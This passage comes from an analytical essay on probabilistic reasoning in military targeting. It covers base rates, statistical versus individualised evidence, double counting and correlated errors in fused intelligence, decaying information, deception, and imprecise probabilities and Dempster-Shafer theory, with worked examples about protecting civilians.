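In a thought experiment, a philosopher can stipulate the base rate. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, imagines that a taxi causes an accident in a town where six out of ten taxis are red. Some early readers objected that there might have been more green taxis in that part of town at that hour. Thomson thinks the objection is mistaken, but invites anyone who shares it to suppose that the mix was the same there. An intelligence analyst has to rely on an estimate, often a rough guess at an armed group's strength divided by a population figure that may be years old. If a system learned its scores at one base rate, they also need correcting before anyone uses them at another. It is a separate question whether the prior should reflect the legal presumption that a person is civilian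 in case of doubt, since that presumption is not an estimate of how many people are civilians.

Lists of suspects can also lead analysts to count evidence twice, because the evidence that put someone on a list is already reflected in the list's base rate. Suppose that 0.5% of the province's residents are fighters, that an intelligence agency lists everyone who has called a certain number, and that half of the people on the list are fighters. An analyst can start from the province, with odds of 1 to 199, and then count the call. The call's likelihood ratio must be 199, so the odds become even. Or the analyst can start from the list and leave the call out, which also gives 50%. But an analyst who starts from the list and then counts the call gets odds of 199 to 1, or a probability of 99.5%. This is an easy mistake to make if one office compiles the list and another reviews the call records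 without knowing how the list was compiled.

A person who reviews a machine's proposal can also count the same evidence twice. Wolf distinguishes reviewers who re-examine the data the system used from reviewers who check something it did not use. Re-examining the data can uncover a wrong name or a faulty record, but if the reviewer simply finds the data as suspicious as the system did, the agreement adds no evidence. Checking something new can change the odds, as long as the new feature's likelihood ratio among flagged people is not 1.

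### Ninety-five fighters in a hundred

Suppose an analyst has managed to settle on a reference class, the 100 men who live in a certain quarter, of whom 95 are fighters and five are civilians. One of them steps into the street. The attacker knows nothing else about him, so the probability that he is a fighter is 0.95. May the attacker treat him as one?

Lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about courtroom versions of this puzzle. In one of Thomson's examples, two men who both want a third man dead fire shotguns at him independently. Tice's gun holds 95 pellets and Simonson's holds five. A single pellet kills the victim, and nobody can tell whose it was. There is a 95% probability that Tice fired it, yet Thomson expects readers to be uneasy about convicting him of murder on the strength of that number. Shaviro's *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice* discusses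 a prison yard where 24 of 25 prisoners take part in killing a guard while the other hides in a shed. The probability that a randomly chosen prisoner is guilty is 96%.

The philosopher Ross notes that psychologists have confirmed this reluctance in experiments. Courts are less consistent. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* points out that they reject purely statistical evidence in some kinds of case and accept it in others, such as lawsuits over exposure to toxic substances.

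*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two lawsuits over an accident with a bus. In one, a witness identifies the bus as belonging to the Blue Bus Company, and 70% of such identifications are right. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts usually accept the first kind of evidence and reject the second, although the probability is the same.

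Their explanation starts from the idea that a belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to someone else, the witness would probably not have named Blue Bus, but the company would still have owned 70% of the buses.

The belief about the man in the quarter fails this test, because the attacker would have believed the same thing if the man had been one of the five civilians. A belief based on seeing him fire a mortar would be different, because a civilian would hardly ever be seen doing that.

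A belief can pass the sensitivity test and still probably be wrong. Trumbull's drone flags only one school bus in ten, so if a flagged vehicle had been a school bus, the drone would most probably not have flagged it. Yet where there are twenty buses for every armoured vehicle, two-thirds of the drone's flags are wrong. Sensitivity is closely related to the false positive rate, but the risk to civilians also depends on the base rate. The example does not refute Enoch and colleagues, who claim only that a sensitive belief is better than an insensitive one when other things are equal, but it does show that sensitivity is a poor guide for a system that looks for a few people among millions.

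They also deny that courts should sacrifice accuracy for sensitivity. If they had to choose a legal system for their children, they would choose the one that convicts fewer innocent people, even if its verdicts fell short of knowledge. In a later paper, *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, they call the opposite preference "knowledge-fetishism". They object to statistical evidence because of its effect on incentives. If 98% of the people in a stadium entered without paying, and courts convict on that figure alone, someone at the gate will be convicted with or without a ticket and so has no reason to buy one.

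The argument applies fairly well to the quarter. If an army attacks any man who lives there, a resident gains no safety by staying out of the fighting, and a fighter gains none by giving it up unless he can also move away. Civilian protection depends on not taking part in the fighting, so this practice removes one of the reasons to stay out of it. But the argument works only if the residents have some idea of how the army chooses its targets. Enoch and colleagues accept that their account gives no reason to treat statistical evidence as inferior where these incentives are absent.

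The legal scholar Michael Pardo prefers a different test, called safety. Roughly, a belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. Enoch and Spectre defend their account against this proposal in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019). The quarter would be a hard case for safety too, since it is unclear whether a one-in-twenty chance of error means the attacker could "easily" have been wrong.

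**Individualised evidence.** According to Thomson, the evidence in such cases lacks a causal connection to the fact it is supposed to prove. If a witness reports that the taxi looked red, the taxi being red would explain why it looked that way. A drunken party for the red company's drivers earlier that evening would also count, because it would help explain why a red taxi crashed. The share of red taxis in town has neither kind of connection to the accident.

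The answer for the quarter then depends on why so many of its men are fighters. If an armed group houses its members there, the man probably lives there because he is a member, and his address is individualised evidence even though it is also a statistic. If the men grew up there and most of them later joined, he would have lived there whether or not he joined, so his address is not individualised evidence.

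This is a useful way to sort proxy features. Working as a courier causes a person to travel, whereas joining an armed group does not change a person's ethnicity. But individualised evidence can still be weak, as Thomson accepts. Zaidan's work as a journalist also caused him to travel.

Thomson wants a causal connection because it provides something like a guarantee, so that a correct conclusion is not just luck. How firm the guarantee must be depends on the stakes. Someone who says there is cold chicken in the icebox needs little assurance if the worst outcome is a wasted trip to the kitchen, but a great deal if a mistake would be terrible. The harm from failing to act on a true belief must also be weighed. An attacker cannot undo the killing of a civilian but may be able to find a fighter again after letting him go. Letting the man go would be worse if he were about to launch an attack,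 but any sign of that would be evidence about him in particular.

Others think the reluctance to rely on statistics is a mistake. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that statistics can be enough to establish legal responsibility, and Shaviro suggests that people may resist them partly because the numbers are so stark. An eyewitness can be just as unreliable, but testimony has no stated error rate. On this view, if a probability of 0.95 would be enough with any other kind of evidence, it is enough with statistics.

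The case for this view is clearest when the two kinds of evidence favour different targets. Suppose the attacker can strike either the man from the quarter or a man named by an informant whose identifications are correct 80% of the time. An attacker who insists on individualised evidence will choose the man the informant named, and will be four times as likely to kill a civilian as one who chooses the man from the quarter.

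However, the same reasoning applies to every man in the quarter, and an attacker who followed it a hundred times would be certain to kill five civilians. Defenders of this reasoning can reply that a hundred attacks based on separate identifications, each 95% reliable, would also kill five civilians on average. That is correct, but it may be a reason to worry more about attacks based on such identifications, rather than less about attacks in the quarter.

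A court usually has to decide on the evidence the parties bring, but an attacker can often keep watching. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target still applies when the starting probability is high, though a high figure makes further watching less likely to change the conclusion. At 0.95, the odds that a man is a fighter are 19 to 1. If he then does something ten times as common among civilians as among fighters, the probability that he is a fighter falls only to 66%. If the true share of fighters in the quarter was 70%, it should have fallen to 19%. Thomson can stipulate the number of pellets in each gun, but an army will seldom have counted the fighters in a quarter, and if it overestimates their share, it is less likely to recognise the civilians there as civilians.

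## What happens when several sources are combined?

An attacker who keeps watching the man from the quarter will collect more evidence about him, perhaps an informant's account, an intercepted call and drone footage. Engineers call merging such sources into one estimate data fusion, or sensor fusion if the sources are sensors. In Bayesian terms this is repeated updating, in which the posterior after one report becomes the prior for the next. Voss notes that the intelligence assessments commanders receive are often fused in this way, and that support from a different type of source helps reduce uncertainty. How much it should reduce uncertainty depends on whether the sources could all be wrong for the same reason.

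### Conditional independence

Multiplying the reports' likelihood ratios gives the right answer only if the reports are conditionally independent. This means that, once the candidate's status is given, one report makes another neither more nor less probable. For two reports E₁ and E₂ about a military objective:

P(E₁ and E₂ | M) = P(E₁ | M) × P(E₂ | M)

The same must hold for civilians.

Conditionally independent reports can still agree most of the time. Two good informants will usually give the same account of a building because both have seen what goes on there. Conditional independence only rules out other reasons for agreement. If the first informant mistakes a home for a headquarters, the second must be no more likely to make that mistake about this home than about any other.

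Suppose the prior is 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19, and three reports arrive, each with a likelihood ratio of 5. If they are conditionally independent, the odds become 5 × 5 × 5 / 19 = 125/19, and the probability is 0.87. If all three repeat one original source, the evidence counts only once, so the odds become 5/19 and the probability is 0.21. A system that wrongly treats these reports as independent will present a candidate who is probably civilian as probably a military objective.

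The general rule is to assess each new report given those already counted. The likelihood ratio for a second report is the probability of receiving it if the target is a military objective, divided by the probability of receiving it if the target is a civilian, with both probabilities conditional on the first report. If the second source copies everything the first one sends, the copy was certain to arrive in either case, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it does not change the estimate.

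Many reports are only partly independent of each other. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how much evidence such reports add in artificial cases where each is right 65% of the time. The table shows the value of a second and third report that agree with the first and come from the same source. A value of 0.5 means that two such reports would shift the odds as much as one independent report. The last column applies their figures to a prior of 0.50.

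| Correlation between the reports' errors | Value of second report | Value of third report | Probability after all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| 1 (copies) | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |

Even a modest correlation makes the third report nearly worthless.

Shao and colleagues also asked four language models to combine reports like these, after telling them exactly how the reports depended on one another, which an intelligence analyst seldom knows. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to the correct probabilities. Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three copies of one report almost as if they were three independent reports. Telling the models to count each source only once helped Haiku with copies, but it made Opus and Sol less accurate when the reports were independent, because they discarded good evidence.

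### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of how uncertain things depend on one another. Each circle stands for one uncertain thing, such as a candidate's status or the content of a report. An arrow from one circle to another means the second depends directly on the first, and a table of probabilities describes how.

For three independent reports, the diagram has a circle for the candidate's status and an arrow from it to each report. For three reports that repeat one informant, one arrow runs from the status to the informant's account, and three run from the account to the reports. The reports contain information about the status only through the account, so an analyst who had already read the account would learn nothing more about the status from the reports.

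Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2019), in *Shared Evidence*, used a slightly larger network in an experiment about medical diagnosis. A patient has a 50% chance of having a disease. A cell sample contains a marker in 90% of cases if the patient is ill and in 10% if not. Technicians report the marker 80% of the time when it is present and 20% of the time when it is absent.

One positive report raises the probability of disease to 0.74. A positive report from a second technician raises it to 0.89 if the two examined different samples, and to 0.85 if they examined the same one. Reports from more technicians on that same sample could never raise the probability above 0.90, because that is the probability of disease when the marker is known for certain to be present.

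The 196 participants gave much the same estimates whether or not the two technicians had shared a sample. This was a demanding test, since the correct answers differ by only four percentage points. The difference was larger in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019), where participants had to guess a number from four messages. In one task, the underlying signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. One group saw those signals. The other saw the 12, then the average of 12 and each remaining signal, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6. Simply averaging the second group's messages gives 9.88, because the 12 counts several times.

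The second group knew how the messages were produced and could have worked out the original signals from them. On a scale from 0 (full correction) to 1 (no correction), their median was 0.68, compared with 0.05 for the group that saw the signals directly. Higher pay barely helped. Enke and Zimmermann report in their appendix that the median fell to 0 in a simpler version with two messages. Their participants could mostly do the arithmetic but failed to notice the overlap, and showing them both kinds of message led most to the right answer.

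People may notice that one source depends on another and still not allow for it when they update their beliefs. In *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies* (2025), Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch gave 465 people a story about a suspicious fire. Most preferred to hear from an investigator who had not read the first investigator's report, but that investigator's conclusions did not change their beliefs more than those of one who had read it. This may be partly because everyone saw both later reports and had to imagine not having seen one of them.

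Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Dependencies in evidential reports*, argue that dependent evidence can be more informative than independent evidence. Suppose a rare sign is visible in 20% of images of headquarters and 1% of images of homes, and that analysts spot it 80% of the time but also report it in 10% of images where it is absent. If two analysts independently report it in the same image, their reports have a combined likelihood ratio of 8.3. If they report it in two unrelated images of the building, the ratio is 5.0. The ratio is higher for the same image because the main doubt is whether the sign is there at all, and a second look at that image helps resolve it.

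### Where hidden dependence comes from

In **circular reporting**, a claim passes through several offices and returns to its starting point looking like confirmation. A presidential commission investigated why American intelligence had wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The *Case Study* on Iraq in its 2005 report observes that daily reports on one topic give an impression of confirmation even when they share a source. Virtually all the intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

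Two computers can also count the same evidence repeatedly. *State Estimation* (2026) works through a case in which two systems keep exchanging their estimates and each treats the other's as new evidence. Their calculated uncertainty shrinks towards zero, although the only real data arrived at the start. With the prior of 0.05 and the ratio of 5 used above, counting one report five times raises the probability to 0.994.

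The commission also found that reporting from a known fabricator had remained in use because the agencies had no uniform requirement to recall it. Similarly, if a fusion system stores only the current probability and a source turns out to be lying, nobody can remove that source's contribution, because there is no record of which reports went into the estimate.

An error can spread when one algorithm feeds another. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account made with the AI Now Institute, software translates a resident's messages and classifies his social media posts. It combines the posts with his contacts and movements into a risk score. An analyst then has three minutes to review the evidence, and reads the posts in automatic translation. If the software mistranslates a post, the error can affect the post's classification, the risk score and the analyst's impression,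 which would look like three separate findings in agreement.

The resident's score also depends on how many of his contacts belong to the opposing army. The story leaves open how the military knows which ones do. If the military relies on the same scoring system, the reasoning is circular, since his score raises his contacts' scores and theirs raise his. A human reviewer who has seen the score before examining the file is not an independent source either.

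Different sensors can fail together under the same conditions. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews faults in the sensors of self-driving cars. Bad weather can degrade both cameras and laser scanners, while radar is less affected. Agreement between a camera and a laser scanner is therefore weaker evidence in fog than on a clear day.

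Separate programs can also make errors in the same cases even when they don't share a sensor. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...*, trained image classifiers with different designs on different data. Even the most diverse classifiers had errors with a correlation of about 0.6. At that correlation, two systems that are each wrong in 10% of cases are both wrong in 6.4% of cases, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Giving the classifiers data from different simulated sensors reduced the correlation but did not remove it. These were small experiments on simple images.

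Later work found the same pattern in language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more models with the same correlation would not raise the effective number of independent models above about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they agreed. Some shared errors may reflect ambiguous questions, since the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, but Kohli found that difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

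The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to share more of their errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. Targeting systems from different suppliers could also share errors if they learn from the same files of past targets.

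Multiplying likelihood ratios can overstate the evidence when several traits have the same cause. Suppose that 60% of fighters and 20% of civilians in a city have recently moved home. Everyone who moved has a new address, new neighbours, new daily routes, new contacts and a new overnight phone location, and, for simplicity, nobody else has any of these five traits. Each trait has a likelihood ratio of 3, so a system that multiplies them gets 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243. But the five traits together show only that the person has moved, so the correct ratio is 3.

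If 1% of residents are fighters, the system gives someone with all five traits a probability of 0.71, but the correct figure is 0.03. The error grows as war drives civilians from their homes. Once 60% of civilians have also moved, the correct ratio is 1 and the traits are no evidence that someone is a fighter. A system that still relies on the old figures will give displaced families high scores.

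Statisticians call a classifier that treats all features as conditionally independent "naive Bayes". Many modern classifiers do not make this assumption. They learn from combinations of features and can detect that five traits always occur together, but only if those features appeared together in their training data. The problem returns when somebody combines the outputs of separately built systems that all used the same change of address.

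### Fusing sources when the overlap is unknown

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that systems exchange what is new in their observations rather than their full conclusions. If that is not enough, it suggests conservative methods such as covariance intersection, which combines numerical estimates, such as two estimates of a vehicle's position, without overstating their joint certainty, whatever the correlation between them. This method loses some accuracy. A simple counterpart for likelihood ratios is to average them instead of multiplying them, so that three reports with a ratio of 5 each give a combined ratio of 5.

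"Conservative" here means claiming less certainty, which does not always protect civilians. Suppose the probability that a building is a military objective is 0.87, and three independent observations follow, each five times as probable if the building is civilian as if it is a military objective. The correct posterior is 0.05, but a system that counts the three observations as one calculates 0.57. Treating reports of civilian status as copies without good reason makes a mistaken attack more likely, so caution about double counting has to depend on the direction of the evidence as well as its source.

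### When information gets old

All the calculations so far assume that the candidate's status stays the same while evidence accumulates, but a building may return to civilian use, and a fighter may be wounded or surrender overnight. Voss notes that an image shows a single moment and that analysts may need to verify it again. Investigators have blamed some mistaken strikes on outdated information.

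Robots face a milder version of the problem, since furniture moves between visits to a room. *Perpetua* (2025) models features of a place that appear and disappear, often between observations. The simplest such model has two states and alternates between a prediction step, which allows for changes since the last observation, and an update step, which applies Bayes' rule to the new observation.

Suppose that a building in military use has a 9.5% chance each day of returning to civilian use, and that a civilian building has a 0.5% chance of becoming a military objective. If the probability of military status today is p, then tomorrow, without any new evidence, it is:

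p × 0.905 + (1 − p) × 0.005

The prediction step lowers a building's probability of military use from 0.87 today to 0.79 tomorrow, 0.44 after a week and 0.08 after a month. The probability approaches 0.05, the long-run share of such buildings in military use, rather than zero. If a report with a likelihood ratio of 5 arrives after a week, the update step raises the probability from 0.44 to 0.80. A system that skipped the prediction step would apply the same report to the week-old 0.87 and get 0.97.

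The prediction step applies only to periods without observation, when the lack of new reports is uninformative and the old information becomes less reliable with time. If a drone watches the building all week and sees no military activity, that absence is evidence and needs its own likelihood ratio. If a database records only the date of the last positive report, its users cannot distinguish between these two cases.

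How quickly confidence should decay depends on the object. A bunker may stay in military use for years and a borrowed garage for an hour. Rates learned in one place may also be wrong in another. *Which Objects Stay?* (2026) describes a robot that corrects the rates in its map as it goes, by comparing how many objects have disappeared with how many were predicted to. Suppose 5 disappearances were predicted and 15 occurred, and that the initial assumption carries as much weight as 5 predicted disappearances. The correction is (5 + 15) / (5 + 5) = 2, so confidence in every remaining object declines twice as fast. This works because the robot keeps returning to check, and an army that seldom re-examines the entries on its target list will not learn how quickly they go out of date.

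Very frequent observations cause a different error. Consecutive video frames are almost identical, as Gottschalk and colleagues point out, so they are not independent observations. If a system gives each frame a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 and multiplies these ratios at 25 frames a second, a prior of 0.05 rises to 0.83 after one second and 0.998 after two, even if the camera has seen only one ambiguous object.

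### Deception and adaptation

People respond to being watched, so likelihood ratios estimated from past data can become outdated. Suppose that, in past data, a certain sign appeared at 60% of headquarters and 6% of civilian buildings, a likelihood ratio of 10. The enemy then learns that the sign gives its headquarters away and conceals it at most of them, so that only 12% still show it. The ratio falls to 2. If the prior probability that a building is a headquarters is 0.05, a building with the sign now has a probability of 0.10 of being one, but a system trained on the old data will give 0.34.

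If the enemy also stages the sign at empty civilian buildings, so that 24% of civilian buildings show it, the ratio drops to 0.5 and the sign becomes evidence of civilian status. Collecting more of the old data would only make the outdated ratio look more precise.

Concealment also makes the sign's absence weaker evidence that a building is civilian. Under the old figures, the sign was less than half as likely to be absent at a headquarters as at a civilian building (0.40/0.94 = 0.43). After the enemy adapts, the ratio is 0.88/0.94 = 0.94, so the absence is hardly evidence at all. Civilians adapt too, and if they switch off their phones after hearing that phones attract attention, a switched-off phone will no longer distinguish them from fighters who do the same.

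A single deception can mislead several sources at once. Suppose that each of three sources reports military activity at 50% of headquarters and 10% of civilian buildings, so that each report has a ratio of 5. If the reports are conditionally independent and the prior is 0.05, three of them again give a posterior of 0.87. If the enemy also stages activity at 2% of civilian buildings, well enough to fool all three sources, the probability of three reports about a civilian building rises from 0.001 to about 0.021. The combined ratio then falls from 125 to about 6, and the posterior falls from 0.87 to 0.24. Such deceptions are rare, but they account for most of the cases in which all three sources are wrong.

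Suspecting deception can itself mislead analysts. Before the 2003 invasion, most American agencies believed that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, and they had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets it had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts dismissed this explanation as a "cover story". The commission concluded that they had made their theory almost impossible to disprove by treating even contradictory facts as support. After the war, investigators found that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes.

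The analysts had good reason to give Iraq's statement little weight, since a government with a secret centrifuge programme would probably have said the same thing. But the statement should then have left the probability almost unchanged, like the absence of weapons in the Mosul footage. The match with the declared rockets was separate evidence and harder to dismiss. Before treating it as deception, the analysts would have had to estimate how often a country hiding centrifuges would buy tubes that matched its rockets exactly.

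## What if the likelihoods themselves are unknown?

Analysts could not have looked up how often a country hiding centrifuges buys tubes that match its rockets, because there have been too few such countries to estimate a frequency. Any likelihood they gave that purchase would have been a guess. Bayes' rule handles guesses and measurements the same way, and a reader cannot tell from the posterior which were used.

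Suppose a system gives a warehouse and a farm the same 0.7 probability of being military objectives. Investigators have examined 998 earlier buildings with the same signs as the warehouse, and 699 of them were military objectives. They have examined only eight with the same signs as the farm, and six of those were military objectives. If the system starts by treating every possible share of military objectives as equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the next building a probability of (military cases + 1) / (all cases + 2). This is 700/1,000 for the warehouse and 7/10 for the farm, so a commander who sees only the scores cannot tell that the farm's score is based on far fewer cases.

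### The weight of evidence

In 1921, the economist John Maynard Keynes called the missing information the weight of an argument. Peden, in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, describes it as the quantity of relevant evidence in the premises. Keynes observed that new evidence may raise or lower a probability, but either way gives us "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, 2014).

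A probability expresses the balance of the evidence, meaning how strongly it favours one answer over another. In the worked example for Bayes' rule, the last two observations cancelled each other out and left the probability at 0.47, although they increased the weight of the evidence, meaning how much of it there was.

Weight is related to the difference between chance and ignorance. A person betting on a coin known to be fair is uncertain only about the toss. If the coin may be biased either way, they are also uncertain about the odds, but they may assign a probability of 0.5 to both bets.

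Many people treat bets with known odds differently from bets with unknown odds. In a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. People often prefer betting on red to blue, which suggests that they think red is more likely. Yet they also prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow", which suggests that they think blue is more likely. No single set of probabilities fits both choices if people simply want the best chance of winning.

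One explanation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy for why people avoid bets with unknown odds is that they suspect someone has rigged them. That suspicion would be reasonable in war, where an enemy can stage the signs that analysts look for.

The investigators know the odds for the warehouse because they have seen how often buildings showing the same signs are military objectives, but they hardly know the odds for the farm.

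### Distributions, ranges and uncommitted belief

We can record the difference by putting a probability distribution over the unknown share. For buildings like the warehouse, there is a 90% probability that the true share of military objectives lies between 0.68 and 0.72. For buildings like the farm, the 90% range is 0.45 to 0.90, and there is a 9% probability that most such buildings are civilian. Both distributions have an average of 0.7.

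Others prefer a range of probabilities, known as an imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a committee whose members each hold a definite probability and update it by Bayes' rule. Suppose there are no earlier cases like the farm, and specialists can say only that the prior lies between 0.10 and 0.40 and the likelihood ratio between 3 and 12. A member who chooses a prior of 0.25 and a likelihood ratio of 7 gets a posterior of 0.70. The most sceptical member gets 0.25 and the least sceptical 0.89, so the committee's answer is the range from 0.25 to 0.89.

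Ranges also help when nobody knows how two errors are related. The earlier probability of 0.81 that classification and identification are both right is correct only if their errors are independent. Without that assumption, the probability can be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.90.

Dempster-Shafer theory lets an analyst leave some belief uncommitted. Suppose the only evidence about the farm is an informant who calls it a weapons store, and the analyst thinks there is a 40% chance that the informant is reliable. If the informant is unreliable, the report is not evidence either way. The analyst therefore assigns a "mass" of 0.4 to "military objective" and the other 0.6 to "military objective or civilian", without dividing it between the two.

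The theory then gives each status a belief, which is the total mass that supports it specifically, and a plausibility, which is the total mass compatible with it. The farm has a belief of 0.4 and a plausibility of 1 for "military objective", and a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.6 for "civilian". For the well-studied warehouse, the masses might be 0.69 for "military objective", 0.29 for "civilian" and only 0.02 uncommitted.

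### Turning belief functions into probabilities

To choose an action, users of the theory often convert these masses into ordinary probabilities. The usual method, Philippe Smets's pignistic transform (from the Latin word for a bet), divides uncommitted mass equally among the possibilities it covers. The farm gets 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 and the warehouse gets 0.69 + 0.01 = 0.70, so the conversion removes the difference that the theory was meant to record.

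An equal division is not neutral either. Suppose an unreliable informant would call a building a weapons store half the time, whatever its status. With a prior of 0.5, Bayes' rule then also gives a probability of 0.70 that the farm is a military objective. If only one such building in ten is a military objective, the probability is 0.21.

*Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events* (Sudano, 2015) compares Smets's method with four alternatives, using an example in which a system must identify an aircraft as friendly, neutral, hostile or unknown. The beliefs in the four identities sum to 0.33, so the other two-thirds of the mass supports groups of identities, such as "friend or neutral", without favouring any one identity within a group. The system shows a human operator every identity whose probability exceeds 0.0455. The table gives the results for three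 of the methods.

| How the method divides shared mass | Friend | Neutral | Unknown | Hostile | Identities shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.398 | 0.343 | 0.153 | 0.105 | All four |
| In proportion to belief | 0.518 | 0.405 | 0.030 | 0.047 | Friend, neutral, hostile |
| In proportion to the resulting probabilities, recalculated until they settle | 0.542 | 0.387 | 0.032 | 0.039 | Friend, neutral |

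The other two methods, which rely on plausibility, also keep all four identities on the screen.

The evidence is the same in every row, but the probability that the aircraft is hostile ranges from 0.039 to 0.105. An operator who sees only "friend" and "neutral" has fewer options to weigh, which is part of Sudano's purpose. But the operator cannot tell that "unknown", which Sudano considers the identity with the riskiest response, had a plausibility of 0.39.

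Sudano also proposes a measure of how much information a set of probabilities contains. It rises from 0.09 in the first row to 0.32 in the last. But the measure depends only on how concentrated the probabilities are, and a formula can concentrate them without making them more accurate. Sudano suggests choosing a method according to how complete the evidence is, with equal division as the fallback.

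### The case for a single number

Many Bayesians accept that the warehouse and the farm differ but see no need for a new kind of probability. A decision needs one number, and for both buildings it is 0.7. If a commander has to decide now and can learn nothing more, the chance of hitting a civilian building is 30% either way.

On this view, the less is known about the likelihoods, the further new evidence would move the estimate. If investigators examine three more buildings with the warehouse's signs and find them all civilian, the warehouse's probability of being a military objective falls only from 0.700 to 0.698. Finding three civilian buildings with the farm's signs would lower the farm's probability to 0.54. Philosophers call a probability resilient if new evidence would change it little.

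Resilience here means how little the probability would change with new evidence about what the signs mean. A report about the building itself, with a known likelihood ratio of 0.25, would lower the probability to 0.37 in both cases. Further surveillance is therefore just as informative at the warehouse as at the farm, but at the farm it is also worth finding out how often the signs indicate military use.

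Weight matters more when an army applies the same estimate repeatedly. Of 100 buildings like the warehouse, the civilian number should be fairly close to 30. Of 100 like the farm, 10 or 55 could easily be civilian, because an error in the estimated share applies to all 100.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this reply is limited, because resilience describes the difference between two bets with the same probability but does not justify preferring the one with known odds. If nothing more can be learned about either target, a commander who would attack the warehouse but not the farm needs some other reason.

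One possible reason is that high scores based on rough guesses are often overestimates. Suppose the evidence on each of 100 buildings supports a probability of 0.5, but a system's scores are 0.2 too high for half of them and 0.2 too low for the rest. Every building that scored 0.7 should have scored 0.5. A correctly calculated posterior doesn't need to be lowered for this reason, so the argument applies only if the farm's 0.7 is a guess.

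### Objections to ranges and belief functions

Ranges can leave a decision open. If the threshold for attack is 0.6, some members of the committee would attack the farm and others would not. The philosopher Mark Kaplan distinguishes this indecision from indifference. If a commander were indifferent between striking and continuing to watch, a slight improvement in either option would settle the matter. An undecided commander may stay undecided even after learning that the drone has enough fuel to watch for another ten minutes.

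Indecision is less of a problem in targeting than in betting, because an attacker can default to not attacking. A rule could allow an attack only if the whole range of posteriors is above the threshold, which would spare the farm. But that rule also compares a single number, the lowest posterior, with the threshold, and somebody has to choose where the range ends. If the specialists had set the lower limit of the prior at 0.05 instead of 0.10, the lowest posterior would have been 0.14 instead of 0.25.

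The width of a range is also an imperfect measure of the weight of evidence. Two reliable witnesses who contradict each other may produce as wide a range as no witnesses, although they provide far more evidence.

New evidence can even widen a range of probabilities, an effect called dilation. Suppose an analyst gives a building a probability of exactly 0.5 of being military, and an informant then reports on it. The analyst knows only that the informant's chance of being right is between 0.1 and 0.9. Whether the informant calls the building military or civilian, the probability becomes a range from 0.1 to 0.9. The analyst therefore knows before hearing the report that it will make the estimate less precise.

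Dilation seems defensible in this example. An analyst who averages the informant's chance of being right to 0.5 would keep the original probability of 0.5 after the report, which hides the possibility that the informant is either very good or working for the enemy. Critics regard dilation as a defect of imprecise probabilities, but Eva and Stern argue in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that a much broader class of theories also allows rational people to become less opinionated as they learn more.

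Another difficulty, belief inertia, is harder to defend. A committee that starts with every prior between 0 and 1 ends with every posterior between 0 and 1, however strong the evidence, unless the evidence completely rules out one of the answers. Someone who began in total ignorance would therefore hardly ever learn anything. The philosopher Nicholas Smith discusses both dilation and belief inertia in arguing that Dempster-Shafer belief functions are a better way to respect the evidence.

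Dempster-Shafer theory has a well-known problem, which the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh illustrated with two doctors who disagree about a diagnosis. Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying their masses and assigning each product to what the two claims have in common. It discards the products of contradictory claims and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

Suppose one source gives a building 0.99 for "headquarters" and 0.01 for "hospital", while another gives it 0.99 for "school" and 0.01 for "hospital". The two sources overlap only on "hospital", where the product of their values is 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and rescales what is left, so the combined belief in "hospital" is 1, even though each source gave it only 0.01.

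Defenders of Dempster's rule can answer that Bayes' rule would reach the same conclusion from the same inputs, because each source gave zero to the other's preferred answer and left "hospital" as the only possibility. If each source instead moves 0.01 from its preferred answer to "any of the three", Dempster's rule gives "headquarters" and "school" a belief of 0.49 each and "hospital" only 0.015. Zadeh's example is still a warning, because a change of 0.01 in the inputs reversed the conclusion, and a system that discards conflicting evidence may not show its users how much it discarded.

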